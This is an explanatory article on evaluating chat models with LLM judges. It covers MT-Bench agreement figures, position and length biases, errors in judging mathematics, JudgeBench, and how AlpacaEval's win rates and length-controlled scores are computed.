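Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions themselves, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. One mathematics question defines *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 and asks for *f*(2), and its follow-up asks for an *x* that makes *f*(*x*) zero. Since *f*(2) is 0, a model that answered the first question correctly already has the answer to the second.

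The group tried three grading formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, briefly compares them, and then chooses A, B or a tie. The prompt lists six qualities to consider, including helpfulness and creativity, and instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. In single-answer grading, the judge receives one answer and scores it from 1 to 10, again after a short explanation. The third format adds a reference solution to the prompt. The judge first checks the answers against it and corrects any mistakes, and considers only correctness and helpfulness.

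Comparing twenty models pairwise takes 60,800 verdicts (190 pairs, 80 questions, two turns and both orders of the answers), while single-answer grading takes only 3,200. But single-answer grading can miss small differences between two models, and its scores may shift if the judge changes.

The published MT-Bench score uses single-answer grading and averages the 160 grades. Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, so by the Vicuna Team's method, Vicuna-13B would have 80 percent of GPT-3.5's quality. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61, compared with 6.4 in the earlier evaluation. The questions, the prompt and Vicuna's training data had all changed, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The average also hides large differences between subjects. In the humanities, Vicuna won 47.5 percent of its comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 53.8 percent, but in mathematics Vicuna won only 18 percent and GPT-3.5 won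 63.8 percent.

When the group put each turn of a two-turn conversation in a separate prompt, GPT-4 sometimes attributed one assistant's earlier answer to the other. In one case, a user asked for a detailed plan for "your second example". One assistant's second example was a Dalí painting and the other's was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 marked the first assistant down for not writing about the *Mona Lisa*. Showing both conversations in full in one prompt made such mistakes much rarer.

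### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The 58 human judges of MT-Bench came from more than ten universities, and Zheng and colleagues paid them $20 for every 20 questions. They define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows the results for the first turn; the second-turn results are similar.

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
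|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| A person and the majority of people | 90% | 81% |
| Two judges guessing at random | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. A judge can do this without having better judgment than the people if it usually sides with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds.

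The third row is a fairer standard because it shows how well a judge would do by always voting with the majority. Its figures are slightly inflated, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4 was 5 points short of it with ties left out and 15 points short with ties counted.

Leaving ties out also removed more than a third of the votes, including every case where swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict. The 85 percent figure therefore covers only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person chose a winner.

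When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. These people called the explanation reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 can help people judge better. But GPT-4 can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict, and the experiment could not show how many of the 34 percent had been right the first time.

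With ties excluded, agreement rose from about 70 percent for closely matched pairs of models to almost 100 percent for very unequal ones. Nine of the study's fifteen pairs included Alpaca or LLaMA, the two weakest models. Such pairs raise the average, but GPT-4's advantage over LLaMA is obvious without a benchmark. Developers usually want to compare a model with a close competitor or with last week's version, and the lower figure applies to those comparisons. Since guessing gives 50 percent agreement, a judge could reach 70 percent by agreeing with the person on 40 percent of the questions and guessing at random on the rest.

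Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and report that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. Most of that drop probably has little to do with chance, because their percentages leave ties out and their kappas appear to count them. With ties left out, 85 percent would give a kappa of 0.70. With ties counted, Zheng and colleagues' 66 percent gives 0.49, almost exactly the newer value.

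The newer judges hardly improve on GPT-4's agreement with people. In Norman and colleagues' tests, they agreed with the MT-Bench voters on 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges with ties included and found agreement of 58 to 71 percent, depending on the judge and the prompt. These models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, so scores are probably limited by how often the voters disagree with one another. MT-Bench can therefore show whether a judge is adequate, but it is poorly suited to distinguishing good judges from excellent ones.

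### The order of the answers

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 percent of cases, favoured the first answer in 30 percent and favoured the second in 5 percent. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46 percent of cases and Anthropic's first Claude model in 24 percent. Claude's consistency rose to 56 percent when the group renamed the assistants, so part of its inconsistency came from favouring the name "Assistant A".

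Asking for two scores instead of a verdict, as the Vicuna Team had done, lowered GPT-4's consistency to 51 percent.

GPT-4's explanations changed along with its verdicts. In one example, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna each listed rules of business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed because it covered dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 called that one more detailed because it covered titles and eye contact. Both explanations were accurate but incomplete, since each list had items that the other lacked. A developer who read only one of them would have no reason to doubt the verdict.

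Wang and colleagues at Peking University measured how much the order of the answers affected Vicuna's original evaluation. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3 percent of the 80 questions when its answer came first and on 23.8 percent when it came second. Swapping the order changed the outcome on 37 questions, although GPT-4 was instructed not to let the order affect its judgement. ChatGPT, when used as the judge, preferred the second answer, and Vicuna's win rate rose from 2.5 percent when its answer came first to 82.5 percent when it came second.

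Against Alpaca, by contrast, Vicuna won 92.5 percent of GPT-4's verdicts whether its answer came first or second. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8 percent of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA but on 67.5 percent between GPT-3.5 and Claude. Order matters most when GPT-4 rates the two answers as similar in quality, which is also when it agrees least with people. Consistency also varied by type of question, from 86 percent in mathematics and coding to 42 percent in writing and 36 percent in the humanities.

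### Remedies for position bias

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and if the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. Another option, which takes half as many calls, is to ask once and choose the order at random, so that neither model benefits overall.

Swapping and random order give the same result on average. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 30 percent of questions and decides the rest on merit, preferring model A on 60 percent of those. With swapping, A wins 42 percent, loses 28 percent and ties 30 percent, or 57 percent if a tie counts as half a win. With random order, A wins about half of the 30 percent by chance, which also brings its total to about 57 percent. Swapping takes twice as many judgments but removes this random variation, which matters on a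 small set of questions. Neither method can recover the 60 percent A would have won on merit alone, so position bias still makes two models look more alike than they are.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4's verdicts. The Vicuna prompt asks for scores before an explanation, so the model can't base its scores on that explanation. Three of the researchers judged all 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. GPT-4 matched the key on 52.7 percent of questions with the original prompt, 56.5 percent when it explained first, and 62.5 percent when the researchers also averaged three samples in each answer order. The three researchers individually matched the key 71.7 percent of the time, though each had a vote in it.

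Handing the least certain 20 percent of questions to people raised GPT-4's figure to 73.8 percent. This overstates the improvement, because the answer key was the majority vote of the same three people, which made those 16 questions correct by definition. Handing over 16 questions at random would have given about 70 percent.

Zheng and colleagues also put three examples of good judgements in the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same and each request cost four times as much.

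Swapping can even lower a judge's measured accuracy. Soumik tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4 to 62.3 percent because a tie is never the right answer there. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, since it discards correct verdicts. But many of those verdicts were probably lucky, because a judge whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges chose the correct answer on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where it changed, which is no better than chance.

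### Position bias in newer judges

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether position bias is still a problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) describe a test run in October on 439 questions, in which they swapped the order of the answers and subtracted the verdict changes that occur when the same prompt is sent again. The swap hardly changed the verdicts of the five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But all eight typed decision models in the study were sensitive to order. These models are a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and they cost far less to run.

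Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found much more bias a month later. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, kept the summaries to about the same length, and made four judges choose between them without allowing ties. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24 to 53 percent of the verdicts. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article from the top to the bottom could switch their preference from the first summary to the second.

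The two results are compatible. Zarei and colleagues used older or cheaper judges, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and summaries so similar that often neither was clearly better. Lukassen and colleagues used newer judges and pairs in which one answer was known to be better. When Zarei and colleagues let the judges declare ties and had them assess each criterion in turn, disagreement between the verdicts in the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent.

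Soumik also calls position bias negligible in current judges, but on weaker evidence, because that test used pairs of identical answers and the judges of 2023 passed it too, always declaring a tie. Norman and colleagues found large differences between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from half. Flash also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a question in the same order wouldn't have revealed the bias.

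### Errors in mathematics and reasoning

The Vicuna Team noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks". To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct.

GPT-4 could often solve the problems it misjudged. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The two answers GPT-4 was grading were $115 and $295. It correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. When given the question without the answers, it got $280.

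Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading reduced the failures to 6 in 20. It could still see the assistants' answers, however, and sometimes copied them. When two assistants were asked how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10, one correctly answered 19, and the other worked through the cases but miscounted and answered 20. GPT-4 repeated the second assistant's working almost word for word, including the wrong count, and marked the correct answer wrong.

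The group then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate request and put its solution in the judging prompt as a reference. Failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, so the improvement came from solving the problem without seeing the wrong answers. The test had only ten questions, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The method can't help with problems the judge can't solve.

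*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and checked the answers against a key. When a question had both right and wrong answers, they paired a right one with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style. The benchmark has 350 pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge compares each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

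GPT-4o chose correctly on 56.6 percent of the pairs. Tan and colleagues describe many strong models as only slightly better than random guessing, although tossing a coin for every verdict would score 25 percent under their rule. When they gave GPT-4o the questions to solve, it got 54.6 percent right, close to its score as a judge. The two scores were also close for other models overall, but not in every subject. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it (75 against 59 percent) and worse at judging code than at writing it (60 against 74 percent).

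Better problem-solvers make better judges, as we would expect if judging depends on being able to solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of JudgeBench pairs on which each judge chose the correct answer. Norman and colleagues scored less strictly, asking for one verdict per pair and leaving out ties, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Judge | Tan and colleagues | Norman and colleagues |
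|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 75.4 | |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | 80.9 | |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | | 96.4 |

Unlike GPT-4o, the o1 and o3 models reason at length before they answer. Some of the later improvement could come from contamination, since the pairs have been public since 2024. Even so, the best judges of early 2026 made about a ninth as many errors as GPT-4o on the same pairs, but their agreement with the MT-Bench voters was only about two points higher.

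Judges with a reference solution also do well on much harder questions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in many fields. Ten judges compared each answer with the verified solution and marked it correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90 percent of the judging set-ups agreed.

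The judges differed more in the kind of mistake they made. Some mostly accepted wrong answers and others mostly rejected right ones, and the share of errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between judges. With an error rate of 3.5 percent, a judge whose mistakes all went in one direction would raise or lower a model's score by 3.5 points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

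## How AlpacaEval turns GPT-4's preferences into a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, ten times as many as MT-Bench, and the judge gives only one verdict on each. It reads the tested model's answer next to one from a fixed reference model and chooses the better one. The win rate is the share of instructions on which it chooses the tested model. The Stanford group that built AlpacaEval, which included several of the people who made Alpaca, had originally developed the method as a cheap substitute for the people who supply feedback during training.

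### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs people to compare answers for the reward model and later to judge whether the trained model has improved. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to let researchers study such methods without paying people for either task. Their own crowdworkers cost about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or $3,000 for one set of 10,000 training comparisons, plus $242 for each model evaluation.

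They replaced human judges with a set of OpenAI models prompted to choose the better of two answers. With a single prompt, GPT-4's choices matched people's about as often as people's matched one another's, but they were too consistent to imitate human judgment. One person's vote differed from the majority of three others 35 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for GPT-4.

This consistency gave misleading results in training. With human feedback, training a model to earn a higher reward improved its answers up to a point and then made them worse, because the reward model only approximates what people like. With feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt, the decline never appeared, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer. The group therefore created 13 annotators from different models and prompts and reversed 25 percent of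 their verdicts at random, which reproduced the decline seen with human feedback. For evaluation, they kept the 13 annotators but left out the random reversals, which don't change the ranking.

To test the whole system, Dubois and colleagues trained models on simulated feedback and had the simulated annotators evaluate them. They then repeated both steps with people giving the feedback and judging the answers. The table shows how often each model's answer beat one from the reference model, text-davinci-003. GPT-4, ChatGPT and untuned LLaMA were existing models, so only their evaluation differs between the columns.

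| Model | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA-7B after reinforcement learning | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA-7B tuned on 10,000 of them | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Across all the models with both scores, the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. These models include easy cases such as GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA, but the correlation was still 0.94 among the models the group trained itself. The win rates matched less well. The model trained with reinforcement learning lost to text-davinci-003 in the simulation but beat it in the human version. AlpacaFarm could therefore show which training method was better, but not how often people would prefer the resulting model.

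### The 805 instructions

The group wanted test instructions that resembled real requests. They had a record of what visitors typed into Alpaca's public demo but couldn't publish it for privacy reasons, so they combined five public test sets.

| Source | Instructions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | Written by researchers, and used in Alpaca's blind comparison with its teacher |
| Open Assistant | 188 | From the volunteer project that also supplied Guanaco's training data |
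| Koala | 156 | Test set of another LLaMA-based chatbot from 2023 |
| Anthropic | 129 | Test set for helpfulness |
| Vicuna | 80 | Written by GPT-4 |

One instruction asks for the causes of the Great Depression, another for help with handwriting, and a third for Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as a rap song. None of the three has a follow-up turn.

The group also picked 200 harmless requests from the demo by hand and evaluated eleven models on both sets. The win rates on one set predicted those on the other with an *r*² of 0.97. This supports using the instructions to represent the kind of request that people sent to Alpaca in early 2023. It is little evidence about long documents, large programming projects or other work that people give to newer models.

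The Self-Instruct requests are the largest part of the set, but they were the least effective at distinguishing models when AlpacaEval's makers compared models on 80 instructions from each source. This fits the earlier result in which Alpaca and text-davinci-003 tied on requests from this collection. The makers suggested that these requests could be removed, but version 2 still has all 805 instructions.

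### From an answer to a score

AlpacaEval uses AlpacaFarm's instructions with a simpler procedure. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a single judge replaces the pool of 13, since the variation among human annotators isn't useful for evaluation. The makers also raised the limit on answers from 300 to 2,000 tokens and had text-davinci-003 write new reference answers without the old limit. In version 1, each comparison works as follows:

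1. The tested model answers the instruction. The program already has the reference model's answer on file.
2. If the program has a saved verdict on the same instruction and answers, it uses that. If the two answers are identical, each model gets half a point.
3. Otherwise, the program puts the answers in random order. The instruction itself determines the random choice, so a repeated run uses the same order.
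4. The program inserts both answers into a prompt, under neutral names such as "model_1" and "model_2". The prompt asks GPT-4 to help create a leaderboard by giving the ranking "that the majority of humans would give".
5. GPT-4 returns the two names with their ranks and no explanation. It runs at temperature 0, meaning that it always writes the most probable token.
6. The program reads the ranks, works out which answer belonged to which model, and gives the tested model 1 for a win or 0 for a loss.

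The win rate is the average of these scores as a percentage:

$$W = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of instructions, 805, and *pᵢ* is the tested model's score on instruction *i*.

Suppose the instruction is "How did US states get their names?", Vicuna-13B's answer appears as model_2, and GPT-4 ranks model_2 first. Vicuna scores 1, whether its answer was far or only slightly better. If it wins 567 of the 805 comparisons, its win rate is 70.4 percent.

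A different set of similar instructions would give a slightly different result. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. When every score is 0 or 1, it is

$$SE = 100\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{N-1}}$$

where *w* is the win rate as a fraction. For 70.4 percent this gives 1.6 points, so a plausible range for Vicuna, about two standard errors either way, runs from 67 to 74 percent. The formula covers only the luck of which instructions are in the test. If GPT-4 consistently rewards something that users don't care about, adding instructions makes the error bar smaller and leaves the mistake where it was.

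### The version 1 board

These are the main results that AlpacaEval's makers published for version 1.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Range of two standard errors either way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3 | 93.9 to 96.7 |
| Claude | 88.4 | 86.2 to 90.6 |
| ChatGPT | 86.1 | 83.7 to 88.5 |
| Guanaco-65B | 71.8 | 68.6 to 75.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4 | 67.2 to 73.6 |
| text-davinci-003 (reference) | 50.0 | fixed |
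| Alpaca-7B | 26.5 | 23.5 to 29.5 |
| text-davinci-001 | 15.2 | 12.8 to 17.6 |

Guanaco-65B and Vicuna-13B differ by 1.4 points, less than the 1.6-point standard error of either score, so the table gives no good reason to prefer one to the other. Detecting larger differences takes far fewer than 805 instructions. In a test with 13 models, 150 instructions were enough to separate 74 of the 78 possible pairs.

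Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval is surprisingly low, at 26.5 percent. It had tied with the same model in its makers' blind comparison, and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred a model trained on Alpaca's data to text-davinci-003 40.7 percent of the time. The requests, judges and length limits all changed between these tests, so a win rate means little without a description of how the test was run. AlpacaEval's makers warn that its results aren't comparable even with AlpacaFarm's.

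### Why a weak reference model hides differences

By the time version 2 replaced version 1, the best models were already scoring near the maximum on version 1. Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, as the reference. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) lists the scores of several models under both versions.

| Model | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.7 | 50.0 |
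| Yi-34B-Chat | 94.1 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 93.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 92.7 | 13.9 |
| Claude 2 | 91.4 | 17.2 |
| Vicuna-13B v1.3 | 82.1 | 7.1 |

The first six models are within 7 points of one another in version 1 and 36 points apart in version 2.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings, helps to explain why. Suppose model A beats the reference 95.3 percent of the time, or about 20 wins for every loss. If model B beats A in two comparisons out of three, B's odds against the reference are twice A's, about 40 to 1. B's win rate is then 97.6 percent, only 2.3 points higher than A's. If A won 50 percent of the time instead, the same advantage over A would give B a win rate of 66.7 percent, 16.7 points higher. The standard error is also larger in the middle of the scale, at 1.8 points instead of 0.7, but the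 gap grows much more, so B's lead is about nine standard errors there and three near the top.

The benchmark's own results show the same effect. GPT-4 Turbo was only 2.4 points ahead of the original GPT-4 in version 1, but in version 2 the original won 23.6 percent of direct comparisons. Part of that larger gap may come from self-preference, because GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge in version 2.

A strong reference model causes the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale. Alpaca-7B scores 2.6 percent in version 2, so close to zero that the benchmark reveals little about small differences among the cheap models of 2023. A wider spread of scores isn't necessarily more accurate either. Version 2 gave Yi-34B-Chat almost twice the score of the June 2023 GPT-4, in large part because its answers were longer.

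### Preferences from token probabilities

AlpacaEval 2 came out on 3 January 2024. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, cost about half as much as GPT-4, and a new prompt reduced the cost further by asking for a single token. The prompt labels the two answers "m" and "M", and the judge outputs the label of the better one.

The program doesn't just record which letter the judge writes. It reads the probabilities that the judge gave to both letters and uses them to calculate a score between 0 and 1. If the tested model's answer has the label "m", its score is

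$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_m}}{e^{\ell_m} + e^{\ell_M}}$$

where *ℓ* is the natural logarithm of a letter's probability. Suppose these logarithms are −0.36 for "m" and −1.20 for "M", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30. Under version 1's rule, the tested model would score a full 1. In version 2 it scores 0.70, and the reference model in effect gets the other 0.30. The win rate is still the average over 805 instructions.

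AlpacaEval's documentation includes a real comparison on the question about US state names, using a variant of the judge that explains its choice. GPT-4 Turbo's answer beat GPT-4's, so GPT-4 scored 0. The explanation listed the winner's bold headings and wider range of examples as strengths, and described GPT-4's answer as accurate but less comprehensive. It didn't mention that the two answers traced the name Alabama to Choctaw words with different meanings, "thicket clearers" and "plant gatherers". If the standard judge had compared the same answers and given GPT-4's label a probability of 0.1, GPT-4 would have scored 0.1.

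These fractional scores let a close decision count as close, but the benefit seems to be small. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, once using the probabilities and once counting only wins and losses. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.854 with probabilities and 0.844 without. The probability measures how likely the judge is to write a particular letter, not the share of people who would prefer the answer.

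### How the ranking depends on the reference model

Comparing every model with one reference assumes that preferences are transitive, so a model that beats A should also beat anything A beats. Xu and colleagues tested this by using each of their 20 models as the reference. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Between pairs of rankings, an average of 61 percent kept their rank. Even a one-place move counts as a change, so many of these changes probably involve models of nearly equal quality. Developers are also most likely to consult the ranking when choosing between such models.

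In one case, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. For these results, Xu and colleagues showed the judge every pair of responses in both orders, using two calls per pair. When they simulated a single call in random order, as AlpacaEval does, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen.

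Their remedy is a tournament that compares every model with every other. It raised the correlation with a style-adjusted Arena ranking from 0.81 to 0.85. But for 20 models and 805 instructions, it takes about 153,000 comparisons, even if each pair of answers is judged only once. A smaller version repeatedly matches a new model with the opponent closest to its current rating. It needs about five opponents on a leaderboard of 20 models and performed almost as well as the full tournament.

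### How well the judge matched people

The makers checked their judges on about 650 pairs of answers, each with four votes from crowdworkers. They compared each vote with the majority of the other three, and measured the LLM judges in the same way. The table gives some of the results, with costs and times per 1,000 comparisons.

| Judge | Matched the human majority (%) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
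| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2 | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| One person | 65.7 | $300 | 10 hours |
| Claude | 65.3 | $3.30 | 3 minutes |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 62.2 | none | none |
| ChatGPT | 57.3 | $0.80 | 5 minutes |

At these prices, a full run of 805 instructions costs about $11 with GPT-4 and $242 with human judges. AlpacaEval's makers say a version 2 run costs less than $10.

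GPT-4's lead over a single person comes from its consistency. When GPT-4 judged the same pair four times, one verdict differed from the majority of the others 14.6 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for people. But its most frequent verdict differed from the most frequent human verdict on 28.4 percent of pairs, so running GPT-4 more times would remove little of its disagreement with people. A developer who can afford several human votes on each answer would learn more about human preferences from those votes than from GPT-4.

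The figures also depend on who the people were. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 workers on Mechanical Turk, gave them a test of 25 questions, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70 percent of the time. This small panel was therefore chosen partly for sharing the researchers' taste. AlpacaEval's makers noticed that these workers tended to favour style, such as length and lists, over factual accuracy. The 69.2 percent agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 can stand in for such workers on simple requests, but not that it picks the more truthful answer. If a judge detected a factual error that most of the workers had missed, its measured agreement would fall.

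The makers also compared whole rankings, which matter more to leaderboard users. Across 22 models, win rates based on about 17,700 human votes had a correlation of 0.94 with win rates from GPT-4. This is good evidence for GPT-4's comparisons among models of that period, although 16 of the 22 were LLaMA-7B or versions of it.

All these votes compared answers with those of text-davinci-003, so they don't directly test version 2, where both the answers and the reference are much stronger. The main evidence for version 2 is a comparison with Chatbot Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the two across 38 models, before any correction for length.

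### When to use it, and its condition in 2026

AlpacaEval is meant as a quick and cheap stand-in for human evaluation when a developer has to run many tests on simple instructions. It advises against use in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, because the instructions may not represent advanced use, the judge may favour style over facts, and the test doesn't measure the harm a model could do. It also warns that the instructions probably make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are, and advises users to check the judge against human votes on their own instructions. The leaderboard page says the benchmark isn't a "comprehensive or gold-standard evaluation".

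Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard along with its answers and GPT-4's verdicts. The maintainers offered to rerun the evaluation only for models in the top five, because they lacked the resources to check the rest.

Work on AlpacaEval has largely stopped. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the code as 27 December 2024. By May 2026, the *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page on Beam, a site that tracks AI tools, listed the project as stale, with its last change a year earlier.

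OpenAI is also retiring the models behind the benchmark. It withdrew text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, one day after version 2 came out. Version 1 remained usable because the reference answers were already saved. Losing version 2's judge is more serious. OpenAI's *Deprecations* first listed 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo model that version 2 uses as both reference and judge. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* later gave the date as 23 October 2026. The old verdicts are still available, but without that model, new models need a different judge, and their scores won't be strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

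Researchers still use parts of the benchmark separately. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reprints version 1's ranking prompt and gives it to DeepSeek-V3. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt with a Qwen model as the judge. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) keeps the instructions, but instead of a pairwise choice, the judge applies the paper's own list of criteria to three answers at a time. A recent paper that reports results "on AlpacaEval" may therefore share only the instructions or the prompt with the original, so readers need to check the judge and the reference model before comparing its results with older ones.

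## The bias toward longer answers and its correction

AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tended to choose the longer of two answers, so a developer could raise a model's win rate just by asking the model to write more. In April 2024, three months after its release, the benchmark added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. The new score agreed better with Chatbot Arena. Whether it is also fairer depends on what the extra words contain, which a formula based on length can't measure.

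### How far length could move a score

Dubois and colleagues tested the bias toward longer answers on six models. They asked each model to answer "with as much detail as possible", and separately to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. One of the six, GPT-4 Turbo, is also the reference model, so its ordinary answers score 50 percent by definition. Its detailed answers won 64.3 percent of the time against those ordinary answers, and its concise ones 22.9 percent. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7 percent, behind the open model Mixtral-8x7B at 18.3, but asking it for detail raised its score to 24.4.

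Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, raised win rates further with a more elaborate prompt, which told models to act as an expert and write detailed, relevant and logical answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose to 70.2 percent. Llama 3 70B's rose from 34.3 to 56.5 percent, so it beat GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers more often than it lost to them. The answers may also have improved, but a leaderboard for comparing models shouldn't depend this heavily on one paragraph of instructions.

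People also prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, crowdworkers chose the longer one 64 percent of the time and version 1's GPT-4 judge chose it 68 percent of the time. GPT-4's rate also varied with the wording of the judge's prompt. It was 60 percent with AlpacaFarm's prompt and 74 percent with the one from LMSYS.

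A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2 percent of the time, almost as often as a single person did, but it ranked models poorly. Its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Nine models is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

AlpacaEval's makers suspected that the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers came from how the votes were collected, not from a real human taste. Newer evidence suggests that the taste is real. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature. An answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the prompt, the model and the order of the answers. Lists and headings were associated with a 1.93-point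 increase. When people compared two answers from the same model, the increase associated with length was smaller (1.84 points).

### Padding and information

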